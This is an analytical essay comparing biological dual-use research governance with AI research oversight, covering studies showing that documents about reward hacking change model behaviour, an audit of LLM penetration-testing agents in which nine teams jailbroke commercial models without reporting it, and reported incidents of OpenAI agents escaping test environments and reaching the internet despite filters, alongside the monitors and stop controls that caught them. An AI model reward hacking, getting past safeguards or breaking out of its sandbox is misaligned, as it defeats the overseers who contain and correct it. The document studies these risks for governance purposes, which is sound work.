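**Physical materials.** Suppliers can refuse a biologist's order for DNA, whereas an AI researcher mainly needs computer chips. Training the largest models takes thousands of advanced chips, which governments can track, but smaller models need far fewer. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues estimated in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) that training RoseTTAFold, which predicts protein shapes, would cost about $10,000, while GPT-4 reportedly cost $63 million. Since no supplier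 can stop an attacker later, this difference is a reason for earlier control over what researchers build and release.

A laboratory that shares a modified virus has to grow, pack and ship it, whereas a program can be copied with almost no effort. This is another reason to control AI research earlier, but the controls only need to be in place before release, not before the experiment, because researchers can run an experiment without sharing the file. Easy copying also makes a ban hard to check. Chan and colleagues consider verification the central unsolved problem in this field, since inspectors can account for uranium far more easily than for digital or biological artefacts.

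Most frontier AI research is privately funded, so governments can't control it by attaching conditions to grants. Grinbaum and Adomaitis raise this as an objection to their own proposal. It is a reason to regulate later, when a company offers its system to customers and regulators have more ways to reach it, or else to pass a law that covers research regardless of who funds it. If governments relied on grant conditions alone, a university's phishing study could face stricter rules than a company's far more capable model.

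An expert can list most of the ways an influenza experiment might be dangerous, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose language model. This is a reason to apply controls later than in biology, once the model has been trained, because testing it is more informative than reading a proposal to train it. Projects that set out to build a particular attack are an exception, and can be reviewed as proposals.

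A working attack program requires no laboratory work. Someone who downloads one may be able to use it the same day, which leaves officials little time to react. This is a reason to impose controls earlier, before researchers publish working code. AI models that design proteins or viruses are an exception, because someone still has to make what they design.

A modified flu virus can infect a laboratory worker by accident, so reviewers have to act before anyone creates it. Most experiments with language models produce text, which can't cause harm until someone sends it or acts on it. That is a reason to review them later, because a review before publication can still prevent the harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to programs that can act on other computers, such as Guan and colleagues' worm or the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

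These differences support opposing conclusions, but most are compatible with waiting until an experiment is finished to decide whether to release the result. That approach failed in the H5N1 dispute, but it may work better in AI, where a finished result can often be stored safely on a computer while people argue about it.

### Research papers as training data

AI research also has a hazard with no counterpart in biology, because a paper about misbehaving AI might change how later models behave. Companies train language models on enormous collections of internet text, including papers and articles about AI systems that lie, cheat or resist control.

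In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents about Anthropic's model Claude. Some described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored without doing what the user wanted. Others said Claude never did this. Neither set included demonstrations. In one of the more capable models, training on the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while the second set lowered it to 3.5%. More realistic training afterwards removed the most harmful effects, though some milder ones remained. The documents made up a much larger share of the training data than they would of ordinary web text.

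In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They then asked each model to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one in thousands of imagined situations.

| Text used in training | Harmful choices, on topics the added text covered | Harmful choices, on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
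| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad behaviour had a modest effect, and only on the topics they covered. Once every model had received the same further training in helpfulness and safety, the one trained on those documents made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct when a model has been exposed to it early in training.

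A team at OpenAI then trained a larger model on the same documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that the effects mostly disappeared after the model had learned to reason through problems, and in more realistic tests. In some conversations, the documents about bad behaviour even seemed to improve the model's conduct.

Published research on misbehaving AI has affected a model trained on it in at least one case. In its 2025 report on testing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that about 150,000 published transcripts from one such study had entered the model's training data. An early version sometimes acted as though it had instructions from a fictional company in the study. Anthropic removed most of this behaviour with further training and thinks a wider effect on the model is very unlikely, but it could no longer rely on tests related to the study. There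 is better evidence that publishing such research can undermine safety tests than that it can create a malicious model.

*consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a stronger conclusion from Hu and colleagues' experiment. It argues that publishing descriptions of how AI might cause harm could make autonomous AI more likely to cause it. The later experiments give this only weak support, and there are remedies that don't require secrecy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests filtering predictions of AI disaster out of the training data, though this might make models less capable. Anthropic now adds a machine-readable marker to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can exclude them. Tice and colleagues got better results by adding examples of good behaviour than by filtering. Anthropic has also reduced misbehaviour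 in tests by training models on documents about how they should behave.

Developers can choose what their models learn from, whereas nobody can control what a human attacker reads. The risk that models will learn from published transcripts is therefore a reason to apply controls after publication, when developers select training data. Researchers can help by labelling transcripts, but this only works if developers act on the labels.

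### DURC categories for language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis would apply biology's definitions to AI almost unchanged. They take the seven categories that the American biosecurity board set out in 2007, which closely follow the Fink report, and reword each for language models.

| Research in biology that… | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|
| makes an agent more harmful | More persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks |
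| weakens immunity or vaccines | Output that fact-checkers, watermarks and content moderation can't keep up with |
| helps an agent resist treatment or evade detection | Unpredictable or undetectable behaviour, with no robust way to control it |
| makes an agent more stable or easier to spread | Disguised malicious code, and harmful text produced faster than people can manage |
| changes which hosts an agent infects | Models so cheap that many more people can misuse them |
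| makes a population more susceptible | Growing dependence on AI-generated content |
| creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | New types of harm, and known attacks applied in new ways |

Some of the translations are loose. A virus with a wider range of hosts threatens more victims, but its counterpart in the table is about the number of attackers. More seriously, several entries describe nearly every capable language model. Fink's committee wanted to pick out a few experiments from a large field, and a reviewer can't do that with entries that cover nearly all of it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept this breadth but stress that the DURC label doesn't imply a ban.

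Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge weaknesses in the original biological scheme. It was hard to apply because biologists had to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible" across fourteen categories of damage. It also looked only a few years ahead, while language models may gradually change how people write and what they value. Much of the remaining case for the label is political. Grinbaum and Adomaitis think it would show that governments recognise how much these models affect society.

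They recommend that developers test models for deliberate abuse and unintended harm and publish the results, check the quality of training data, and put hidden watermarks in AI-generated text. They also want clear rules for sharing responsibility among everyone from programmers to users, and they warn against filters so strict that they make language bland. These ideas are sensible, but most concern finished models rather than the approval of experiments, so a government could adopt them without classifying any research as DURC.

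A narrower translation from biology to AI might be more useful. For example, reviewers could look for projects that aim to make malicious software evade detection or spread without human direction. That test would cover Guan and colleagues' worm but exclude most research on language models.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed restricting data instead of models or papers. Their Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which are unrelated to the biosafety levels that laboratories use, sort data by how much an AI model could learn from it about making pathogens more dangerous. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar.

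| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | None of the things below. This level covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users of a managed service that logs and limits requests |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | People with verified identities |
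| BDL-3 | What helps viruses from families likely to infect humans to spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | People with approval for a particular use, inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | People who pass screening first, under the strictest monitoring |

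In the secure environment, researchers would send their code to the data and take away only results that had passed a check. The operator could refuse to let them export a model trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers in England already study patient records in a similar way, but existing examples don't involve training large AI models.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it. Institutional or regional committees would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would handle the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to a separate body. The rules would bind all scientists, including those with private funding, but would lapse for any pathogen causing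 a serious outbreak, when fast sharing matters most. If Congress were slow to act, agencies such as the NIH would issue a first version.

The proposal covers only newly created data because the rules could then apply before AI developers have their own copies. Bloomfield and colleagues also think data is the scarce resource. Many people can obtain computing power and code, but finding out what a mutation does to a virus takes money, expertise and a laboratory. They argue that if the most dangerous data stayed secure, developers could release some biological models openly with less worry that someone would retrain them for harm. Researchers have already retrained one model to recover some of the ability its developers tried to exclude.

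The university team trained its model on public genetic sequences to predict how a virus might escape vaccines, and the Board's rules wouldn't restrict those sequences. But if the team built some variants and measured how well they evaded immunity, the measurements could fall under BDL-4. The 2026 American policy governs that experiment, while the Board would govern who could later train an AI model on the measurements.

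One weakness is that the levels are based on the assumption that a model can't learn the most dangerous things from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already use only sequences to predict how well viruses will thrive, and that the levels would need revision if this became common. They also criticise earlier American policies for making scientists judge what is "reasonably anticipated", yet their own definitions use the same phrase. They expect the Board to replace it with specific viral families, types of data and quantities.

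Restricting datasets would transfer poorly from biology to cyberattacks. An AI agent can generate examples of attacks and test them on an ordinary computer, so restricting one dataset wouldn't make such examples much scarcer.

### Physical steps, accidents and preparedness

Other researchers think governments should concentrate less on information. Moulange and colleagues considered extending dual-use review to the development of biological AI tools but preferred other measures, because universities and start-ups worldwide build these tools and the harmful ones are hard to tell from the harmless. The measures they favoured included testing models for dangerous abilities, checking customers' identities, securing laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

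Later figures support their doubts about controlling development. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the advanced tools that the analysts examined closely and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source.

Physical checks have gaps too. Screening software may miss AI-designed sequences, and Chan and colleagues report that customers can split a dangerous sequence across several orders and that laboratories can make DNA on benchtop machines without involving a supplier. Edward You represented the FBI when officials wrote the first federal guidance on DNA orders, published in 2010. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalls that they did much less to understand customers' intentions than to identify worrying sequences. A supplier who knows only what someone ordered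 can't easily distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker.

In GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026), Sudarshan and Hersman say policymakers have focused on deliberate misuse and paid too little attention to accidents. AI will probably let more people attempt advanced biology, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but lack safety procedures. Sudarshan and Hersman would require proof of good biosafety for access to the riskiest AI models, and set up a register of accidents and near misses. They also want insurers, funders and investors to consider safety standards, and automated laboratories to have rules for when an experiment must stop.

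*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about detecting outbreaks, identifying attackers, responding and recovering. These preparations help whether a disease comes from an attacker, an accident or nature, so they don't require anyone to predict which paper will prove dangerous. But they can't prevent the first infections, and they cost money every year even if no attack comes.

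Few of these writers would abandon information controls entirely. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues include biological data and AI tools in their chapter on prevention, and Sudarshan and Hersman describe biosafety as a foundation for other defences, not a substitute for them. Several of their ideas, though not DNA screening, also apply to software. A hospital with good backups can recover from ransomware regardless of how the criminals learned their methods, and stopping rules for automated laboratories would work equally well for tests of AI agents.

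### Which AI research resembles gain-of-function work

AI research most resembles gain-of-function work when it creates a dangerous ability that didn't exist before and the result could do serious harm if it escaped. Guan and colleagues' worm meets both conditions. So would training a highly capable agent to deceive its overseers in order to study deception. Tice and colleagues' models don't, because they were too weak to carry out a complicated plan. Retraining a biological model to restore dangerous abilities is a partial match, since someone would still have to make whatever it designed. There is a good case for independent review of projects that resemble gain-of-function work before they begin.

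Measuring what an existing model can do is more like testing a virus found in the wild. The danger exists whether or not anyone measures it, though publishing the result may draw attention to it. The comparison is weaker when testers have to build an attack tool around the model, since the tool may be more dangerous than the model alone.

Phishing studies carry no risk of a catastrophic escape, but they can still harm participants and teach criminals, so they need ordinary ethical review and some care over what researchers release. For fixable software flaws, the main decision is how long to wait before publishing.

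Developing a general-purpose model is more like making laboratory equipment than altering a virus. The product is useful for many experiments, and the risk depends heavily on who obtains it and what safeguards it has. That favours testing before release and controls on access, unless the developer expects the model to be dangerous even inside the company.

Analysis on paper resembles gain-of-function work least. Its closest relative in biology is the Fink report's own list of worrying experiments.

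## How AI researchers and companies review and withhold dangerous work

AI research has no equivalent of the federal review body for risky pathogen experiments. Researchers rely mostly on rules that conferences, universities and companies have written for themselves. Academic rules usually apply when someone submits a paper, while companies' rules apply earlier, when a model is in training or staff are about to get access to it.

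### GPT-2 and the Partnership on AI

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion, the full model, in November. OpenAI planned to look for misuse at each step before taking the next. Meanwhile, outside groups studied the larger versions. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for their cause. Cornell researchers found in a survey that readers thought the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version's.

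By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but we can't tell from this whether the delay worked. The model may have been too weak to interest criminals, and since August anyone who wanted a similar model had been able to download the copy the two Brown students made.

Releasing a model in increasing sizes never became standard practice. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, a form of structured access, and said this would bring in money and make misuse easier to stop. It next published the weights of new language models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Before that release, OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. This is a better test than waiting to see what outsiders do, though it assumes that the researchers are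 as inventive as the attackers.

The GPT-2 dispute showed that AI laboratories had no agreed way to make such decisions. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and charities, tried to supply one in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It made six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Researchers should disclose more in their papers, including possible harms, and make it normal to discuss the consequences of research.
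- Research leaders should review those consequences earlier in a project and commend people who identify bad ones.
- Conferences and journals should make such consequences part of peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

This advice was voluntary, and people adopted it unevenly. Conferences did the most, though some had started before the Partnership published anything. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring a statement of each paper's broader impact and sent troubling papers to ethics reviewers. The next year it kept the reviewers but replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Early review stayed rare, and few have copied the Stanford institute that withholds grant money until applicants have worked through their project's risks with a panel. The Partnership itself turned to finished models and in 2023 published guidance on how companies should release them.

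None of the six recommendations specifies what a researcher should withhold. A team could follow all of them and still publish a working attack.

### What six security conferences require

Computer security conferences have gone further and can now reject a paper for neglecting ethics. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the 2026 rules of six of them. In the table, "conditional" means a conference encourages something or requires it only in certain cases.

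| Requirement | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | IEEE EuroS&P | ACM CCS | NDSS | ACM AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required | Required | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Analysis of who is affected | Required | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
| Analysis of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Required | – |
| Steps to reduce harm | Required | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
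| Discussion of misuse | Conditional | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
| Disclosure of ethics-board review | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |

Among five security conferences, USENIX Security has the strictest ethics rules. It requires authors to identify the people their work affects, weigh the harms and explain why they decided to go ahead. CCS refers authors to the same rules, but only if their work raises ethical questions. NDSS expects authors to anticipate the consequences of publishing a study as well as of carrying it out. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give ethics only a sentence or two, so authors have to guess what reviewers will consider adequate.

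None of the six requires every author to discuss misuse. Even USENIX, which requires authors to describe how they reduced harm, lets them simply list any risks they did nothing about. An author can therefore comply by admitting that a tool is dangerous and releasing it anyway.

Conferences also have limited power because they review work only after the experiment is over. They can deny a paper prestige, but its authors can still post the text and code online.

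### An audit of 54 attack agents

Happe and Cito also checked what papers on AI agents for penetration testing had reported before these rules arrived. Penetration testers break into a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, but attackers can use the same agents to break in without permission.

Happe and Cito first searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, in June 2026 and found 215 candidates, of which 35 qualified. They then went through 186 papers citing two early and influential studies in the field and added 19 more, all preprints. To qualify, a paper's main contribution had to be a new agent that used a language model to carry out attacks, and the paper had to report results from running that agent. Happe and Cito left out benchmarks and studies that only measured a model's abilities, so the audit covers researchers who build prototypes and provides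 little evidence about those who evaluate existing models.

Happe and Cito assessed each paper on eleven points. These came from the conference rules and the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research, except one they added themselves, on whether authors had considered how better models would change the risk. Happe scored the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then scored the papers separately, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement.

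| What the paper reports | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Protection for the experiment, such as an isolated network | 91% |
| Some discussion of ethics | 68% |
| The possibility of misuse | 57% |
| Both good and bad consequences | 44% |
| Any advice for defenders | 31% |
| A concrete mitigation against misuse | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harms and a decision to proceed | 7% |

Only eight papers reported a concrete mitigation, which meant telling a vendor about a flaw or a bypassed safeguard, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Most of the teams took care to stop their agent from damaging their own laboratory or its immediate surroundings, but few reported any steps against misuse by other people.

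Half of the papers released something an attacker could use directly, with 39% releasing the code and another 11% printing the offensive prompts without the full code. Only 7% said they were withholding code or limiting access for security reasons. The remaining 43% didn't mention availability.

The gap between 57% and 15% is large, but it depends on a strict definition of mitigation. Only one of the 54 papers reported a new vulnerability, which its authors disclosed to the vendor. The rest mostly automated known attacks, so they had no new flaw to report, and ordinary advice about securing a system might be exactly what a defender needs. Counting generic advice raises the share with some mitigation to 33%. Happe and Cito's most generous reading, which assumes that every team that said nothing about its code withheld it on purpose, raises the share to 70%.

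Happe and Cito also asked whether authors who recognise misuse do more about it. Those authors were much more likely to offer at least generic advice (52% against 9%). Concrete mitigations appeared in 23% of their papers (seven) against 4% of the others (one). Happe and Cito treat this as no real difference because it wasn't statistically significant, but a sample this small could easily hide a real effect.

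More worryingly, nine teams tricked a commercial model into helping with an attack it was meant to refuse, and none reported the trick to the company that made the model. Happe and Cito trace the habit to the field's two earliest papers, one of which they wrote. They want researchers to report these tricks as they would report a software flaw, and to give the company time to respond. This would help where the company runs the model on its own servers, but much less with open-weight models, since nobody can force an attacker to install an update.

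Another nine studies seemed to need an ethics review but disclosed none. Four of these were counted because their agents reached a test system over the public internet, where a mistake could have affected a stranger's computer.

All of this measures only what researchers write down. One team may have warned a company privately and left that out of the paper, while another with a thorough ethics section may have released a tool that criminals now use. Happe and Cito did not count attacks, so their audit can't show whether the 27 papers that released code or prompts did more harm than the 27 that didn't. They describe the omissions as gaps in reporting and don't accuse anyone of misconduct.

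They doubt that the 2026 rules will change much, because an author can satisfy most of them by writing a better ethics section. They would ask authors directly to state the conditions under which a tool is being released and how people can defend against it. That seems right, because teams in this sample that released code or prompts mentioned misuse more often than teams that didn't (70% against 44%). Requiring every team to discuss misuse therefore probably wouldn't make teams more cautious about release.

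### A flaw fixed before publication

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, handled these questions very differently. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft led the study, with colleagues from DNA suppliers and biosecurity organisations.

DNA suppliers use software to compare customers' orders with known dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues tested whether AI could disguise a harmful protein from this software, much as someone might paraphrase a text to get past a plagiarism checker. They took 72 proteins of concern, including toxins and parts of viruses, and used freely available AI tools to design more than 70,000 altered versions. They ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs, and many got through. The team worked entirely on computers and didn't make any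 of the proteins.

The researchers delayed publication and treated the result like an unpatched software flaw. They alerted government officials, DNA suppliers and the makers of the screening programs, and worked with them in confidence for about ten months. The updated programs caught on average about 97% of the altered versions judged most likely to still work.

The paper appeared only after that, and the team still withheld the sequences and some of the code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds this material in several tiers according to how dangerous it is. Applicants must give their identity, employer and purpose, and experts review each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The arrangement also allows for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous, and for another organisation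 to take over if IBBIS closes.

The American biosecurity board had no system like this when it tried to restrict the H5N1 papers. Wittmann and colleagues set one up before they published, and *Science* accepted the arrangement, although journals normally expect authors to share their data with any reader.

The protein team had an easier problem than the people who build attack agents, because a small number of companies could fix the flaw and wanted to. A team that automates well-known attacks on badly maintained computers would have to warn every owner of such a computer. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the protein team was simply more conscientious.

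The procedure also has weak points. About 3% of the versions predicted most likely to work still got past the updated programs. The design tools are public, so a capable attacker who reads the paper could try the same approach without requesting anything from IBBIS. The estimate of which proteins would work comes from computer predictions, because nobody made them.

Even so, researchers who build attack agents could copy parts of it. They could look for someone able to fix the problem before deciding when to publish, and let an independent body hold the code. Czybik and colleagues restrict access to their phishing software, but the terms in the software's record cover only one study, and every other team would have to write its own. A shared custodian would save teams that work and would be harder to accuse of favouritism.

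### OpenAI's pause and stage reviews

A company that trains its own models can face a dangerous result long before anyone writes a paper. OpenAI slowed model development to strengthen its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs.

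This did not prevent another incident on September 20, when an agent in training was practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026), the agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system to look for further gaps.

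OpenAI already had a safety case for this training, meaning a structured, evidence-based argument that it was safe. The argument assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The first assumption was wrong, so a safety case that relied on it alone would have failed, but the monitors detected the breach.

The pause lasted until October 1. Before it ended, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said it was still working towards full safety cases, like those used in aviation or nuclear power.

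OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI trains models in an isolated environment without live internet access, and teams of its own models try to break out of it. Monitors watch everything a frontier research model does. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop a job, and output also stops if the control system fails.

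Before employees can use a model more widely, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect when it doesn't. This review matters because employees may then let the model use the internet and the company's internal systems. That use counts as deployment under the definition used here, even though no customer has seen the model. Before public release, the model undergoes more tests, some by outside groups, and a review of the alerts from internal use.

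These reviews come much earlier than any that a security conference requires. They seem to have had some effect, since OpenAI says it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and other models that didn't yet meet its safety standards. But OpenAI writes those standards and has a commercial interest in passing them. Employees can propose making an incident public, and if colleagues disagree, the question goes to the company's own Safety Advisory Group. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments, and wants a court to order safeguards.

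Outside evaluators could provide a check without a lawsuit. Until recently they mostly tested models through the kind of interface a customer uses, and such tests would never reveal a gap in an internal network filter. In September, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended giving independent evaluators employee-level access to a company's systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would try this. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication.

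### Anthropic's redactions

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had just finished an investigation of this kind at Anthropic. To find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, METR saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the increase.

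Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it.

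There is a real safety argument for withholding such details. If AI is already speeding up AI research, details of how Anthropic achieved this could help other developers speed up too, leaving everyone less time to build safeguards. Even a list of which parts of the work had sped up most would show rivals where to invest, making it what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

But Anthropic would want to hide the same details if it cared only about staying ahead, so nobody can infer its motive from the redactions. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for leaving GPT-4's size and training methods out of its 2023 technical report.

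So it is more useful to look at who loses access and what they would have done with it. When Guan and colleagues cut parts of their worm's design from their paper, they were mainly trying to keep it from attackers. Anthropic's redactions keep information from rival developers, but also from legislators and independent researchers who want to know whether METR is right. Losing their second opinion is a considerable drawback here, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are uncertain how to put it together.

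Even with the redactions, Anthropic let METR publish unwelcome conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Safety is a less convincing explanation for another gap between what Anthropic knew and what it told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers in the private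 version to calculate that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Reading "roughly two" instead of "less than two" would teach a rival almost nothing about how to build better models, but the difference is important to someone judging how close Anthropic was to its own threshold.

The redactions therefore probably serve both safety and competition, and the safety case is much stronger for technical details than for summary estimates. But Anthropic itself decided which redactions served which purpose. IBBIS can share the protein study's withheld data with another team that wants to check the work, without needing the authors to approve that team, whereas METR can't share Anthropic's evidence with anyone.

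Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but prefers a redacted report to none. He also endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. Members of Congress don't train rival models, so Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions wouldn't apply to them unless they leaked what they read.

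## Where the law separates research from deployment

Most AI law treats work differently before and after release. In the European Union, developers can usually study and test a system without following the AI Act until they sell it or put it to use. American export rules stop applying to most unclassified research once it is published. California and New York also regulate how the largest companies use their models before release. Few of these rules were written with research on attacks in mind, and some older criminal laws make defensive research harder.

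### The European Union's exclusions for research

Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two exclusions for research. Paragraph 6 excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Paragraph 8 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Recital 25, part of the explanatory text before the articles, gives respect for the freedom of science as a reason.

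The word "sole" makes the exemption in paragraph 6 narrow. A commercial chatbot isn't exempt from the Act when a laboratory uses it to analyse data, because the chatbot has other purposes. The Act also contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, borrows a test from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, small models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would count as science. A training method that repairs weaknesses in a company's current models would count as product development. On this reading, the Act exempts work that demonstrates a weakness more readily than work that fixes one. Pistillo is cautious about the analogy. Some pure science is enormous,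 such as particle physics at CERN, and EU data protection law counts privately funded and applied work as scientific research.

Paragraph 8 covers more work, but only until a developer puts a system into service. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use", so Pistillo argues that a company can trigger the Act when its own staff start using a new system, though he calls the question open.

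The exclusion in paragraph 8 also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* warns that researchers may interpret this differently, since AI studies often use live data in controlled settings. Czybik and colleagues' phishing test at a university could plausibly count as such testing. Losing the exclusion might not matter much to them, because the Act's detailed rules for these tests concern high-risk systems, such as software for hiring. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, providers' duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. In January 2026 the European Commission acknowledged requests for clearer guidance on the research exemptions, particularly from people in medicine.

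### Duties that begin before a model exists

For the largest models, some duties start long before release. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run, which means a notice can be due before the model exists. The company must then assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, which the Commission considers to begin with that run.

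This seems to conflict with the exclusion for development before release. Probably the duties apply to models that a company intends to put on the market, from the start of their training. A company that plans a release can't avoid them by calling the training run research. A model that is never released may be exempt, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market.

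The Commission interprets "market" broadly. Uploading a model to a public repository counts, and so does using it internally for work that is essential to a product or that affects people's rights. Open release exempts smaller models from some paperwork, but not models with systemic risk. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness.

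### Export rules and the price of secrecy

American export rules apply when someone sends controlled information abroad or shares it with a foreigner, even one working in an American laboratory. The Commerce Department's rules, which cover most dual-use items, exempt published information and fundamental research, in keeping with the Reagan directive's general policy of openness. Research counts as fundamental if results of its kind are ordinarily published and the researchers have not "accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons".

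Researchers can therefore lose the exemption by promising secrecy. Suppose a sponsor pays a university to study attacks on power stations and reserves the right to veto publication. Because the university accepted that restriction, it may need a licence before showing a foreign student any results that include controlled technology. If the team had agreed to no restrictions and posted the same results online, the Commerce rules would no longer apply.

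Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, lawyers who advised the National Academies, pointed out that the sensitivity of the information does not change this outcome. They thought stricter controls might backfire by encouraging researchers to skip security reviews and rely on the exemption for public material. Extending the controls to privately generated research could also provoke free-speech lawsuits. The government had won such cases so far, sometimes narrowly.

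The exemption has limits. Moulange and colleagues note that the Commerce Department still controls some encryption and firearm software after someone posts it publicly, and that the State Department, which regulates weapons exports, doesn't exempt information merely because it is online. They also find the definitions of "published" and "fundamental research" unclear.

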